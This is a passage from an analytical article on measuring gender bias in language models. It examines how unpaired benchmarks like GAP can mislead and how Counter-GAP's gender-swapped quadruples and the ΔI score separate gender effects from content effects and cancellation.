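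The likely explanation is that the stronger models handle both difficulties well. Kocijan and colleagues suggest this because the better models tended to change less. The simple rules also have a disadvantage that real systems don't. The name counts include both men and women, so some of the extra names in a feminine passage may belong to men. Unlike a rule that picks names at random, a trained system can rule out "Robert" as the referent of "she". The researchers also report that the recurrent models changed more than the others, but this is based on only three systems and shifts of at most 0.02.

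The extra names and longer distances therefore cause errors in simple rules but don't explain the gap in stronger models. This weakens one argument against GAP, because Xie and colleagues give these two differences as their examples of why its score is unreliable. They also ran SpanBERT-large on GAP, and it scored 85.1% accuracy on masculine passages and 79.8% on feminine ones, again a ratio of 0.94. Balancing the two properties leaves almost all of that gap in place. The remaining gap could come from gender or from some other difference in content, and weighting can't distinguish the two. Xie and colleagues addressed that question with gender-swapped pairs.

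### Differences that nobody has balanced

Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that GAP may contain imbalances they haven't identified, which their weights would not correct. Zhang and colleagues describe GAP as effectively containing minimal pairs, but their survey provides evidence of some such imbalances.

Their survey measures how often pronouns occur near stereotyped words, compared with how often they would if the two were unrelated. On Winogender this association is zero for every occupation, because each occupation appears equally often with each pronoun. On GAP, however, "driver" and "mechanic" are associated with masculine pronouns, and "librarian" and "caretaker" with feminine ones. Words for traits stereotyped as female, such as "caring" and "gentle", occur 170 times near feminine pronouns and 98 times near masculine ones. If GAP consisted of minimal pairs, the two counts would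 be equal, because swapping gender doesn't change these words.

Webster and colleagues did control some content. For example, before annotation they sampled equal numbers of masculine and feminine passages for each of three grammatical patterns, defined by whether the pronoun comes before, between or after the two names. But this also matched only totals. The final filtering did not make the two halves comparable in difficulty, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it did. The name counts and distances come from the filtered data, and they still differ between the halves.

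Other surveys classify GAP similarly. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists it under "counterfactual inputs", a category it describes as typically consisting of pairs in which only the social group changes. Yet its description of GAP mentions only equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples. The term "pronoun-name pair", GAP's unit of counting, may have added to the confusion.

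The classification matters because researchers still use GAP to decide whether a model has become less biased. *DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce gender bias by putting a worked example of gender-neutral reasoning in the prompt. The researchers generate several candidate examples, discard those that lower accuracy on a development set, and keep the one with the lowest bias score there. On GAP, this reduced a Llama 2 model's bias score from 5.47 to 0.19, which they describe as negligible. The same model's score on WinoBias, which unlike GAP has pairs, fell only from 7.83 to 6.23.

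The two benchmarks measure different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that anything went wrong. But choosing a prompt by its GAP score risks introducing a small bias in favour of women. If part of the original gap was a content effect, removing the gender effect alone would not bring the total to zero, but a bias just large enough to offset the harder passages could.

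## What changed when the missing pairs were added

Kocijan and colleagues decided against swapping genders in GAP because its passages describe real people, so the copies could be false. Fiction mostly avoids this problem. If Tom is jealous of Herbert in a novel, a copy in which Maria is jealous of Julia doesn't contradict any facts about the world. In 2023 the same three researchers and Zhongbin Xie published Counter-GAP, a dataset of passages found in fiction using GAP's method, together with the gender-swapped copies that GAP lacks.

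### From novels to quadruples

Xie and colleagues started with 1,575 fiction books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and BookCorpus, a collection of novels often used to train language models. They used software to find every personal name and every "he", "him", "his", "she", "her" and "hers". A second program guessed each name's gender from statistics on first names, unless a title such as "Mr." already showed it. The researchers then looked around each pronoun for a passage of at most five sentences that named exactly two men and two women. They kept the 2,585 passages that fit one of GAP's three grammatical patterns.

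Each passage has two names of each gender, so the pronoun has two candidates of its own gender, as in GAP. When the researchers swap the genders, they can replace the candidates with the other two names instead of inventing names that might not suit the book. In GAP, the feminine passages have more names than the masculine ones, which can't happen here because every passage has four.

Each passage becomes a quadruple, a set of four texts. Let P be the pronoun, C₁ and C₂ the two candidates, O₁ and O₂ the two people of the opposite gender, and s the rest of the passage. A tilde means that gendered words have their opposites, such as "she" for "he" or "gentleman" for "lady". The four texts are

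- the original, s(P, C₁, C₂, O₁, O₂)
- the original with same-gender names exchanged, s(P, C₂, C₁, O₂, O₁)
- a gender-swapped version, s̃(P̃, O₁, O₂, C₁, C₂)
- another gender-swapped version, s̃(P̃, O₂, O₁, C₂, C₁)

In one of the originals, Tom tries to keep talking to Julia, but she turns to Herbert. On the way home, Maria suggests that Julia has taken a liking to Herbert, and "he told her to mind her own business". The system must identify "he" as Tom.

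Exchanging the names makes Herbert the jealous one. He talks to Maria, she prefers Tom, and Julia remarks on it, so "he" refers to Herbert. In one gender-swapped version, Maria tries to keep talking to Herbert, he prefers Julia, and Tom makes the remark, so "she" refers to Maria. In the other, Julia tries to talk to Tom, he prefers Maria, and Herbert makes the remark, so "she" refers to Julia. The correct referent is always the jealous person, who appears at the same points in the text in every version.

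Each of the four names appears in each of the four roles exactly once, so if a model has trouble with a name such as "Herbert", the trouble isn't confined to one role. But the right answer in the masculine versions is always a masculine name, so if a model handles men's names better than women's in general, that counts as part of the gender effect. This seems reasonable, since names are one of the main ways a text conveys gender.

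The quadruple includes a version with exchanged names because a gender swap changes both the gender and the particular names. A model might change its answer when Tom becomes Maria simply because the name is different, and it would then also change its answer if Tom became Herbert. Including both kinds of edit lets researchers compare them.

### Which swaps survived

Automatic swapping can make a text absurd, as when a man gives birth, or change whom the pronoun refers to. Xie and colleagues therefore had people label all four versions of every passage, 10,340 texts in total. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each text, highlighted the name that the pronoun referred to, and reported anything that contradicted common sense.

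The researchers discarded a whole quadruple if any of its texts contradicted common sense, or if the majority answer wasn't in the same position in all four. The second rule also catches some errors by the program that predicts genders. If it labels a woman's name as a man's, the swapped text has a pronoun that doesn't match the right name, and the annotators' answers are likely to disagree. The researchers then removed quadruples that mentioned real people, and dropped others at random to balance masculine and feminine originals. This left 1,002 quadruples, or 4,008 texts, with 501 originals of each gender.

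About 39% of the original passages survived. Some of the rest were dropped in the random balancing and others may have failed because of careless annotation, so not all of them were bad swaps. The passages aren't easy even for people. On average, 86.5% of the annotators agreed about a text. With three annotators per text, that could mean they were unanimous on about 60% of texts and split two to one on the others.

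The researchers removed a quadruple if readers thought "he" referred to Tom but "she" referred to the person in Herbert's position. This filter keeps the readers' own stereotypes out of the right answers. But it also removes passages that are ambiguous enough for gender to sway people, so the benchmark can't measure models' bias on those passages, where it might be greatest.

Swapping the gender in a text can go wrong before annotators see it. For *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) built software that swaps only the gendered words throughout *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. It needed more than 930 word mappings, and these still couldn't resolve "her", which becomes "him" in "I like her" but "his" in "her coat". Draelos used a language model to choose between the two forms and fixed rules for almost everything else.

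Asking a language model to do the whole swap worked badly. In one sentence of *The Great Gatsby*, the narrator mentions a dog and a Finnish woman who made his bed and cooked his breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's, which Draelos attributes to the model's own gender bias. One sentence is weak evidence, but if a model tends to skip swaps that would defy a stereotype, the benchmark pairs it produces will be defective in the cases that matter most for measuring bias.

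Draelos also tried swapping the names of famous couples, so that Elizabeth became Darcy and Darcy became Elizabeth. The result was hard to read because readers already have a picture of each character. Counter-GAP swaps names in much the same way. Its passages are short and few of the characters are famous, but a language model may have been trained on the books. Xie and colleagues tested BERT and SpanBERT, which were both trained partly on BookCorpus. A model that had memorized the originals might do worse on the altered copies for reasons unrelated to gender.

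### Whether the swapped texts are harder

Xie and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on the original-gender texts with accuracy on the gender-swapped texts. They used four versions of a coreference system, each built on a different language model and trained on OntoNotes. The systems had to find the names themselves. An answer counted as correct only if the system linked the pronoun to the right name and not to the other candidate.

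| Language model | Original gender | Swapped gender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.58% | 61.08% | +0.50 |
| BERT-large | 72.06% | 72.65% | −0.60 |
| SpanBERT-base | 70.21% | 70.21% | 0.00 |
| SpanBERT-large | 76.55% | 76.10% | +0.45 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and some are positive while others are negative. There was no sign that the systems had memorised the originals or performed worse on the edited prose. But the check isn't very precise. For SpanBERT-large the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the swapped texts could be as much as 1.8 points harder without the test detecting it. That is about as large as the gender effect measured for this model on the dataset.

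A small drop in score from swapping would not distort the average gender effect, because half of the originals are masculine and half are feminine. Suppose the true gender effect, measured as the masculine score minus the feminine score, is g, and any swapped text loses c points. The measured effect is g + c on the originally masculine texts, where the feminine version is the swapped one, and g − c on the originally feminine texts, where the masculine version is the swapped one. The average is g. If all the originals had been masculine, the points lost to clumsy swaps would have looked like a bias against women.

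The researchers also examined whether swapping changed results more often for passages originally about one gender. The correlations ranged from −0.030 to −0.083, which they describe as not significant. However, with 1,002 quadruples the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.032, so BERT-base's correlation of −0.083 is 2.6 standard errors from zero. BERT-base probably changes its answers a little more often on passages originally about women. The effect is weakest for SpanBERT-large, the model in the comparison below.

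### One model on three datasets

Xie and colleagues ran the system based on SpanBERT-large on GAP's 2,000 test passages, on the 1,002 Counter-GAP originals alone, and on all 4,008 Counter-GAP texts.

| Dataset | Masculine accuracy | Feminine accuracy | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 85.10% | 79.80% | +5.30 |
| Counter-GAP, originals only | 75.25% | 78.44% | −3.19 |
| Counter-GAP, all four versions | 77.25% | 75.40% | +1.85 |

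The same model looks biased towards men on GAP and towards women on the Counter-GAP originals, which come from fiction. Both datasets are unpaired. When every passage appears with both genders, the model does slightly better on masculine texts.

Adding the missing pairs changed the result from −3.19 to +1.85. The 3,006 added texts are all edited copies of the 1,002 originals, so the books, plots, sentence structures and annotators stay the same. The only difference is that each passage now counts equally towards the masculine and feminine scores.

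Comparing GAP with the full Counter-GAP set is much less informative, because it changes the corpus as well as adding pairs. GAP's passages come from Wikipedia and Counter-GAP's from novels, about half of them historical. Every Counter-GAP passage has four names, while GAP's have about six on average. The fiction is also harder for this system, which scores 82.45% overall accuracy on GAP and 76.85% on the Counter-GAP originals. A fall in the gap from 5.30 to 1.85 points could therefore come from the added pairs or from the model being less biased on fiction than on Wikipedia.

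Xie and colleagues conclude that datasets without pairs can't reliably measure bias and that in this case they amplify it. In absolute size, the gap on GAP is nearly three times the paired gap, and the gap on the originals is 1.7 times the paired gap. But "amplify" is an odd word for a gap that points in the wrong direction, and nobody knows the size of the true effect for GAP. The researchers also suggest that GAP and the fiction originals gave opposite results because different corpora may reveal different biases in a model. This is possible, but neither dataset separates gender from content, so by their own argument the two gaps aren't evidence that the biases differ.

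### Splitting the gap

The earlier algebra split an unpaired gap into a gender effect and a content effect. It used the accuracies m1 and f1 on the masculine and feminine versions of originally masculine texts, and m2 and f2 on the masculine and feminine versions of originally feminine texts. Xie and colleagues didn't publish all four accuracies or this decomposition, but we can estimate them.

The originals give m1 = 75.25 and f2 = 78.44. If exchanging names of the same gender doesn't affect accuracy, the masculine accuracy on the full set is the average of m1 and m2, and the feminine accuracy is the average of f1 and f2. So

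m2 = 2 × 77.25 − 75.25 ≈ 79.3

f1 = 2 × 75.40 − 78.44 ≈ 72.4

| Texts | Masculine version | Feminine version | Gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally masculine | 75.25 | 72.4 (estimated) | +2.9 |
| Originally feminine | 79.3 (estimated) | 78.44 | +0.8 |
| Content effect | −4.0 | −6.1 | |

The average gender effect is +1.85 points and the average content effect is about −5.0, which add up to the −3.19 measured on the original passages. SpanBERT-large does slightly better when the characters in the ambiguous roles are men. But it does much better on the passages that were originally about women, whether the characters are women or men, and this outweighs the gender effect. This result is a real example of the reversed case in the toy table.

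The estimate depends on the assumption about names, which we can partly test. Accuracy was 76.85% on the originals alone and 76.55% on the originals and their name-exchanged versions together. Accuracy on the exchanged versions alone must therefore have been about 76.25%, which is 0.6 points lower, or about six texts in 1,002. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The average gender effect of +1.85 doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is just the accuracy difference on the full set. The content effect does depend on it, and remains −5.0 as long as exchanging names lowers accuracy equally on the masculine and feminine originals. If the whole drop were on one of them, the content effect would be between −4.5 and −5.6.

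The contrast between +2.9 and +0.8 is less well supported. We can also calculate the two gender effects from the published accuracies on original and swapped genders, which already include the exchanged names. This gives +2.3 on the originally masculine passages and +1.4 on the originally feminine ones. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there isn't much evidence that the model is more biased on one set than on the other.

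It isn't clear why the passages about women were easier. The number of names can't explain it, because every Counter-GAP passage has four. In those passages, the correct name might be closer to the pronoun, or the three grammatical patterns might occur in different proportions. The researchers matched the number of masculine and feminine originals, but didn't report matching the patterns. If passages about women really are easier in novels and harder on Wikipedia, there is no general rule for correcting unpaired benchmarks, because even the direction of the correction depends on the source.

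### Whether the reversal could be chance

The gap of −3.19 points comes from 377 correct answers on 501 masculine originals and 393 on 501 feminine ones. That is a difference of only 16 texts. By the formula for two independent scores, the standard error is

√(0.7525 × 0.2475 / 501 + 0.7844 × 0.2156 / 501) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −8.4 to +2.0. A second sample of 1,002 passages from the same kinds of book could easily show no gap, or a small one in favour of men. The data don't establish that unpaired fiction generally makes this model look biased towards women.

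GAP has more passages and a larger masculine advantage. The standard error is about 1.7 points and the interval runs from 2.0 to 8.6, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

The formula for independent scores doesn't apply to the full Counter-GAP set, because the four texts in a quadruple are nearly the same. Xie and colleagues published how often the system's result changed between versions of a passage, and those rates give a standard error of about 0.7 points and an interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 for the gap. This agrees with their test, which found the gap significant at the 1% level. If the 4,008 texts had been unrelated, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, so pairing cut it by about half.

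To see whether adding pairs changed the answer, we should test the change from −3.19 to +1.85 rather than whether −3.19 differs from zero. The change is 5.0 points, the same size as the estimated content effect, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. This gives an interval from about −10 to 0 for the content effect, which is borderline by the usual standard. It is some evidence that passages about women in these books are easier for SpanBERT-large, but a cautious reader would want it replicated in a new sample.

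The disagreement between the two unpaired datasets is stronger evidence. The gaps on GAP and on the Counter-GAP originals differ by 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. The interval runs from 2.3 to 14.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either at least one of the two gaps contains a substantial content effect, or the model's gender effect differs between encyclopedia articles and novels. In either case, a researcher with only one unpaired dataset can't take its gap as a measure of how biased the model is in general.

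All of these intervals treat the texts as a sample from a larger body of writing. But people who use a benchmark usually get a fixed set of texts, and on these 1,002 passages the reversal did happen. A benchmark with only the originals would have shown SpanBERT-large favouring women by three points, while the same passages with their copies show it favouring men by almost two. The copies remove the imbalance whether the feminine passages were easier because of how novelists write about women or because of an unlucky draw.

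Xie and colleagues reported the comparison for only one system, so the experiment is better evidence that missing pairs can reverse a result than that they usually do. On the full set, the other three systems all did better on masculine texts, by 3.59 points for BERT-base, 2.30 for SpanBERT-base and 0.50 for BERT-large, although the BERT-large difference was not significant. They didn't publish those systems' scores on the originals alone, so we can't tell whether the passages about women were easier for those systems too.

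### What this means for GAP's gap

Counter-GAP doesn't measure the gender effect on GAP itself. If the effect were the same 1.85 points as in fiction, content would account for 3.45 points of GAP's 5.30-point gap, or about two thirds. But nobody has measured the effect on Wikipedia passages, and it could be different there. For instance, the model might be worse at recognising the names of women in encyclopedia articles than the ordinary first names of characters in novels.

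Reweighting by Kocijan and colleagues barely changed SpanBERT-large's score, which makes a large content effect in GAP harder to explain but doesn't rule one out. The effect would have to come from something other than names and distances, such as topic, unfamiliar words or sentence structure. This is plausible because fiction also appears to have a content effect that the number of names can't explain.

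Gender-swapping GAP would settle the question. The objection about false facts is serious for passages about famous people, but most people in Wikipedia aren't famous. A researcher could also replace the real names with invented ones in both members of each pair, so that the model reads only about unknown people. Annotators could remove the passages that still made no sense, as they did for the novels. This would measure the gender effect on encyclopedia prose, though it would miss any bias that depends on the real names.

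### Newer models

SpanBERT dates from 2019, and the system in this comparison was trained specifically for coreference. Current language models are far more capable and usually answer a question about the text instead of grouping names and pronouns. No one seems to have published a repeat of the three-dataset comparison with a current model, so the size of the content effect in Counter-GAP is unknown for these models. It could be much smaller, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for gaps.

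Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on GAP itself. Without their bias-reducing prompt, the accuracy differences were 0.6 points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama 3.1, 1.9 for Qwen3-30B and 2.5 for GPT-3.5, all in favour of masculine texts. Even with all 2,000 of GAP's test passages, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points for a model that is 90% accurate, so any of these four gaps could be chance. They are also smaller than the content effect that the pairs revealed for SpanBERT-large. GPT-4o's 0.6 points might mean that it has almost no gender effect on GAP, or that content favouring women hides a larger one.

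*Correct-Detect* (2025) checks whether two sets of texts are equally hard in another way, by testing people on them. Its test sentences contain either only feminine or only masculine names and pronouns, in a 51% to 49% split, so the two sets can't be exact gender-swapped copies of each other. Human accuracy was 49.14% on the feminine sentences and 52.86% on the masculine ones, which the study describes as very similar. The language models it tested did significantly worse on the feminine sentences. The human scores make it less likely that the feminine sentences are much harder in general. But people also did 3.7 points worse on them, and models can struggle with features that don't affect people's accuracy, such as the distance between a name and a pronoun. Testing a model on gender-swapped copies keeps the content the same, so human scores aren't needed for this comparison.

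The four-version design has also been useful outside coreference. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post with all four gender combinations for the poster and the other person. Changing one person's gender changed GPT-5 mini's verdict in 10.7% of comparisons, and 73% of those changes favoured women. Gender swaps in natural text can therefore still reveal large effects in fairly recent models, though blame attribution is a different task from coreference, and this result doesn't show that GPT-5 mini would have a gender effect on pronouns.

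The swaps were checked less thoroughly than Counter-GAP's. Workers rated 100 of the rewritten posts, and the researchers audited 50 themselves. The poster had the intended gender in 92% of the audited posts, so about one swap in twelve may have failed to change the poster's gender as intended. Failed swaps would usually make the measured effect too small.

Unlike Counter-GAP, the study changes the two people's genders independently, so it can separate their effects. For GPT-5 mini, making the poster a woman reduced the odds of a guilty verdict by about a third, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by 9.2. If Sharma and colleagues had changed both people from men to women at once, they would have seen the odds rise about sixfold, with no sign of the leniency towards female posters. Counter-GAP changes all four characters at once, so we can't tell how much of its +1.85 points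 comes from the pronoun and its two candidates and how much from the other two people in the scene.

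## How to score pairs without cancelling opposite biases

Let b be the share of gender-swapped pairs on which a model is right only on the masculine version, and c the share on which it is right only on the feminine version. On all other pairs, the model gets both versions right or both wrong. These pairs add equally to masculine and feminine accuracy, so the difference between the two accuracies is b − c. Inconsistency across genders, the share of pairs on which the swap changes whether the model is right, is b + c.

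A model with b = 10% and c = 10% has an accuracy difference of zero, the same as a model whose results never change. Xie and colleagues call this problem bias cancellation. Their example uses two Counter-GAP quadruples, each with two masculine and two feminine versions of one passage. If a model gets both masculine texts right and both feminine texts wrong in one quadruple, and does the opposite in the other, its accuracy is 50% for each gender. The difference is therefore zero, even though every gender swap changed the result.

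Opposite biases can cancel in practice because stereotypes favor men in some jobs and women in others. A model that expects mechanics to be men and librarians to be women might do better on the masculine version of a passage about a mechanic and on the feminine version of one about a librarian. WinoBias avoids this problem by labeling each sentence in advance as fitting or contradicting a stereotype, so both biases count in the same direction, but passages from novels don't come with such labels.

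### Separating gender from names

Adding b and c prevents cancellation, but the sum also includes changes caused by the new names rather than gender. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the inconsistency that appears when they swap only names of the same gender.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the model's results on the two masculine texts in a quadruple, and v₁ and v₂ its results on the two feminine texts, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Xie and colleagues define

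inconsistency across genders = (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + |u₁ − v₂| + |u₂ − v₁|) / 4

inconsistency within genders = (|u₁ − u₂| + |v₁ − v₂|) / 2

and average each over all quadruples. Their measure of bias, ΔI, is the first average minus the second. They treat a positive ΔI as a sign of bias. If it is zero or negative, they conclude that the inconsistency across genders is mostly noise from the names.

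The table shows what different results on a single quadruple contribute to each score.

| Masculine texts right | Feminine texts right | Accuracy difference | Across | Within | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | −½ |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues give an example of a complete split. In one passage, Scotty tells Chris that Denise didn't give "him" any particulars about why she needed a private detective. SpanBERT-large resolved "him" correctly with the two men in either order, but failed on both feminine versions. In another passage, it got both masculine versions right but only one of the feminine versions. That error could be due to gender or to the order of the names, and the quadruple adds nothing to ΔI.

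The next table gives the results for all four models, in percent. An asterisk marks a score that is significantly above zero at the 1% level. Xie and colleagues didn't publish b and c, but we can recover them from the sum and the difference.

| Model | b | c | Accuracy difference (b − c) | Across (b + c) | Within | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.2 | 8.6 | +3.59* | 20.76 | 15.97 | +4.79* |
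| BERT-large | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.50 | 12.57 | 10.28 | +2.30* |
| SpanBERT-base | 8.0 | 5.7 | +2.30* | 13.62 | 11.08 | +2.54* |
| SpanBERT-large | 4.7 | 2.8 | +1.85* | 7.53 | 6.04 | +1.50* |

BERT-large looks almost unbiased by its accuracy difference, but ΔI shows a significant effect. The model's raw inconsistency of 12.57% would greatly overstate that effect, since swapping names of the same gender already changes 10.28% of results. In all four models, inconsistency within genders is about four fifths of inconsistency across genders, so b + c alone mostly measures how sensitive the models are to names.

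### What ΔI measures

It is tempting to read a ΔI of 2.30 as a bias of 2.30 percentage points, but ΔI is on a different scale from the accuracy difference. Suppose that, as the names vary, a model has a chance p of getting the masculine version of a passage right and a chance q of getting the feminine version right. If the four results are otherwise independent, a masculine and a feminine text give different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For two texts of the same gender, the average probability is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting gives

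expected ΔI = (p − q)²

ΔI estimates the average squared gender effect on individual passages, while the accuracy difference estimates the average effect. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite effects don't cancel, but it also shrinks small effects almost to zero. If a model were 2 points better on the masculine version of every passage, the accuracy difference would be 2 points and the expected ΔI only 0.04. If the gender effect were instead 50 points on a tenth of the passages, half favoring each gender, the accuracy difference would be zero and the expected ΔI 2.5.

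SpanBERT-large can have a lower ΔI (1.50) than accuracy difference (1.85) because quadruples with three right answers, or only one, count towards the accuracy difference but add nothing to ΔI.

Xie and colleagues point out that the accuracy differences are generally smaller than the corresponding values of ΔI, and take this as evidence of cancellation. No effect can exceed 100 points, so its square can't exceed its size, and if all the effects favoured the same gender, ΔI could not exceed the accuracy difference except by chance. SpanBERT-base is weak evidence of cancellation because the excess is only 0.25 points, equivalent to two or three passages. BERT-large is stronger evidence, with an excess of 1.8 points. Its ΔI is 0.023, and the square root of that gives a typical gender effect of about 15 points on a passage, while the average effect is half a point. Cancellation is the most likely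 explanation, though the accuracy difference has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a one-sided bias of around 2 points is just about possible.

The estimates of p and q for any one passage are crude because Counter-GAP has only two texts of each gender. Models that write text may also answer the same question differently each time, so *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares a group of answers for one gender with a group for the other on the same topic. This requires more queries but reduces the influence of chance in any single answer. Researchers can still use pairs by asking about each member many times and comparing the two success rates.

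### Why pairing makes the average more precise

Even for someone who only wants the accuracy difference, b and c are useful because they determine how precisely pairs can measure it. The difference on a single pair is +1 with probability b, −1 with probability c, and otherwise 0. Its average is b − c and the average of its square is b + c, so with n pairs the standard error is

√([b + c − (b − c)²] / n)

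Pairs on which the result doesn't change add almost no uncertainty. For SpanBERT-large, b + c is 0.0753 and Counter-GAP has 2,004 texts of each gender, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. This estimate is slightly below the earlier one of 0.7 because it ignores that each passage supplies two of the 2,004 pairs. An unpaired test would need about four times as many texts to be as precise.

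Pairing reduces the standard error less when a model is less consistent. By the same approximation, it cuts BERT-base's standard error from 1.5 points to 1.0. Pairing would not reduce the error if a model's result on one version of a text were unrelated to its result on the other. A model with SpanBERT-large's accuracy would then get different results on about 36% of pairs, compared with the 7.5% observed for SpanBERT-large.

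Recent reasoning models also treat the members of a pair alike more often than chance would predict. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on. One task, Adult, asks from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Another, Credit, asks whether a person will miss a credit card payment. The researchers wrote each record twice, once about a man and once about a woman.

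Reasoning changed many answers, and when it changed the answer for one member of a pair, it tended to change the other too. If the answers had changed independently, Qwen3-32B would have gained about 744 new disagreements between its answers for men and women on the 5,000 Adult pairs, but it gained about 360. Across the three models and the two gender tasks, assuming independence overestimated the new disagreements by a factor of 1.9 to 4.8. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the text the two members share.

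### When the scores disagree about debiasing

The choice of score can determine whether an attempt to reduce bias looks successful. Xie and colleagues retrained their four models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies to the training texts. One version replaces people's names with placeholders such as "E1", while the other swaps real masculine and feminine names of similar frequency.

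| Model | Score | No augmentation | Placeholders | Real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Accuracy difference | +3.59* | +1.90 | +0.20 |
| | ΔI | +4.79* | +2.30* | +1.85* |
| BERT-large | Accuracy difference | +0.50 | +2.99* | +0.95 |
| | ΔI | +2.30* | +1.75* | +1.30 |
| SpanBERT-base | Accuracy difference | +2.30* | +5.14* | +0.95 |
| | ΔI | +2.54* | +2.54* | +1.25 |
| SpanBERT-large | Accuracy difference | +1.85* | +0.35 | +0.65 |
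| | ΔI | +1.50* | +1.45* | +0.15 |

With real names, BERT-base's accuracy difference fell to 0.20 points, but ΔI was still 1.85 and significant. A ΔI that high requires at least 19 passages on which the model was right on both texts of one gender and wrong on both texts of the other. The augmentation nearly balanced the errors between men and women, but the model's success on particular passages still depended on gender. A researcher using only the accuracy difference would probably report that the bias was gone.

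Placeholders made BERT-large less biased as measured by ΔI but much more biased as measured by the accuracy difference. For SpanBERT-base, the accuracy difference more than doubled while ΔI didn't change, which could happen if effects that used to cancel now favour the same gender. Xie and colleagues conclude that augmentation tends to reduce the accuracy difference more easily than ΔI. This is true of BERT-base and SpanBERT-large, but placeholders increased the accuracy difference in the other two models. Real names look better by either score, since they leave ΔI significant in only one model and the accuracy difference significant in none.

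The same disagreement appears in newer models. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had language models assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions built from hospital records. The descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The study then instructed the models to ignore demographics and judge only clinical severity. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap between women and men in the share assigned to the two most urgent levels fell from 2.1 percentage points to 0.6, but the swap still changed the level in 11.7% of pairs. Based on the published ratios, the model rated the woman as less urgent in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in 5.0% before the instruction. With it, these shares were about 6.1% and 5.6%, so the changes were split more evenly but were just as frequent.

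Reasoning had a similar effect in Pan and colleagues' experiment. On the Adult task, it reduced the gap in "yes" answers between men and women for all three models, from 2.1 to 0.4 points for QwQ-32B. But the share of pairs with different answers rose from 3.2% to 9.0% for QwQ-32B, and from 2.0% to 13.3% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The gap alone suggests that reasoning makes these models fairer, while the disagreements suggest the opposite. However, the experiment did not include swaps within a gender, so some of the new disagreements may arise because long chains of reasoning are sensitive to any small change in wording. For this reason, *Compared to What?* (2026) compares gender swaps with harmless edits.

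The relevant score for an organisation worried that women as a group will get worse service is b − c, since errors that fall equally on men and women don't put either group behind. But a woman who waits longer than she would have as a man isn't helped if a man elsewhere waits longer than he would have as a woman. The relevant score for this kind of individual harm is b + c, or ΔI where the benchmark allows it. Publishing b and c separately lets readers calculate both the difference and the sum.

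### How often opposite effects cancel

The share of effects that cancel ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the model. The table compares results from three 2026 studies. A flip is a pair on which the model's answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct. Here, b and c are the shares of flips favouring each gender. Several net effects are calculated from published rates and ratios.

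| Model | Task | Flips (b + c) | Net effect (size of b − c) | Share of flips that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Choosing between two proposals | 9.4% | 9.1 points | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing between two proposals | 9.7% | 3.7 points | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Emergency triage | 12.0% | 4.4 points | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fact-checking | 23.6% | 2.2 points | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Fact-checking | 6.5% | 0.3 points | 96% |
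| Nemotron-3-Super | Emergency triage | 43.8% | 1.8 points | 96% |

The fact-checking results come from *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026), which tested whether six models judged 8,243 real political statements to be true, each with a masculine and a feminine version of the speaker's job title. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected the claim "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate" from a "Former Male President" but accepted it from a "Former Female President". It also accepted a false claim about Abraham Lincoln from a male judge but rejected it from a female one. The paper calls such changes instability when they have no clear direction, and directional bias when they mostly favour one gender. The models sampled their answers at random, so some answers would have changed even if the gender had not.

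*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) uses scenarios in which a man and a woman propose different decisions, then swaps who proposes which. When the swap changed Qwen3-14B's choice, the model chose the woman's proposal 98.5% of the time, so almost nothing cancelled. Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice about as often but chose the woman's proposal in only 69% of those cases. The two models look equally biased if we count only flips, but the net preference for the woman's proposal is two and a half times as large for Qwen3-14B.

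Liu and colleagues used the pairing to test the direction of the bias. If gender had no average effect, the difference between the woman's and the man's proposal in each scenario would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore reversed the signs of these differences at random many times and checked how often the total was as large as the real one. All seven models they tested significantly favoured the woman's proposal.

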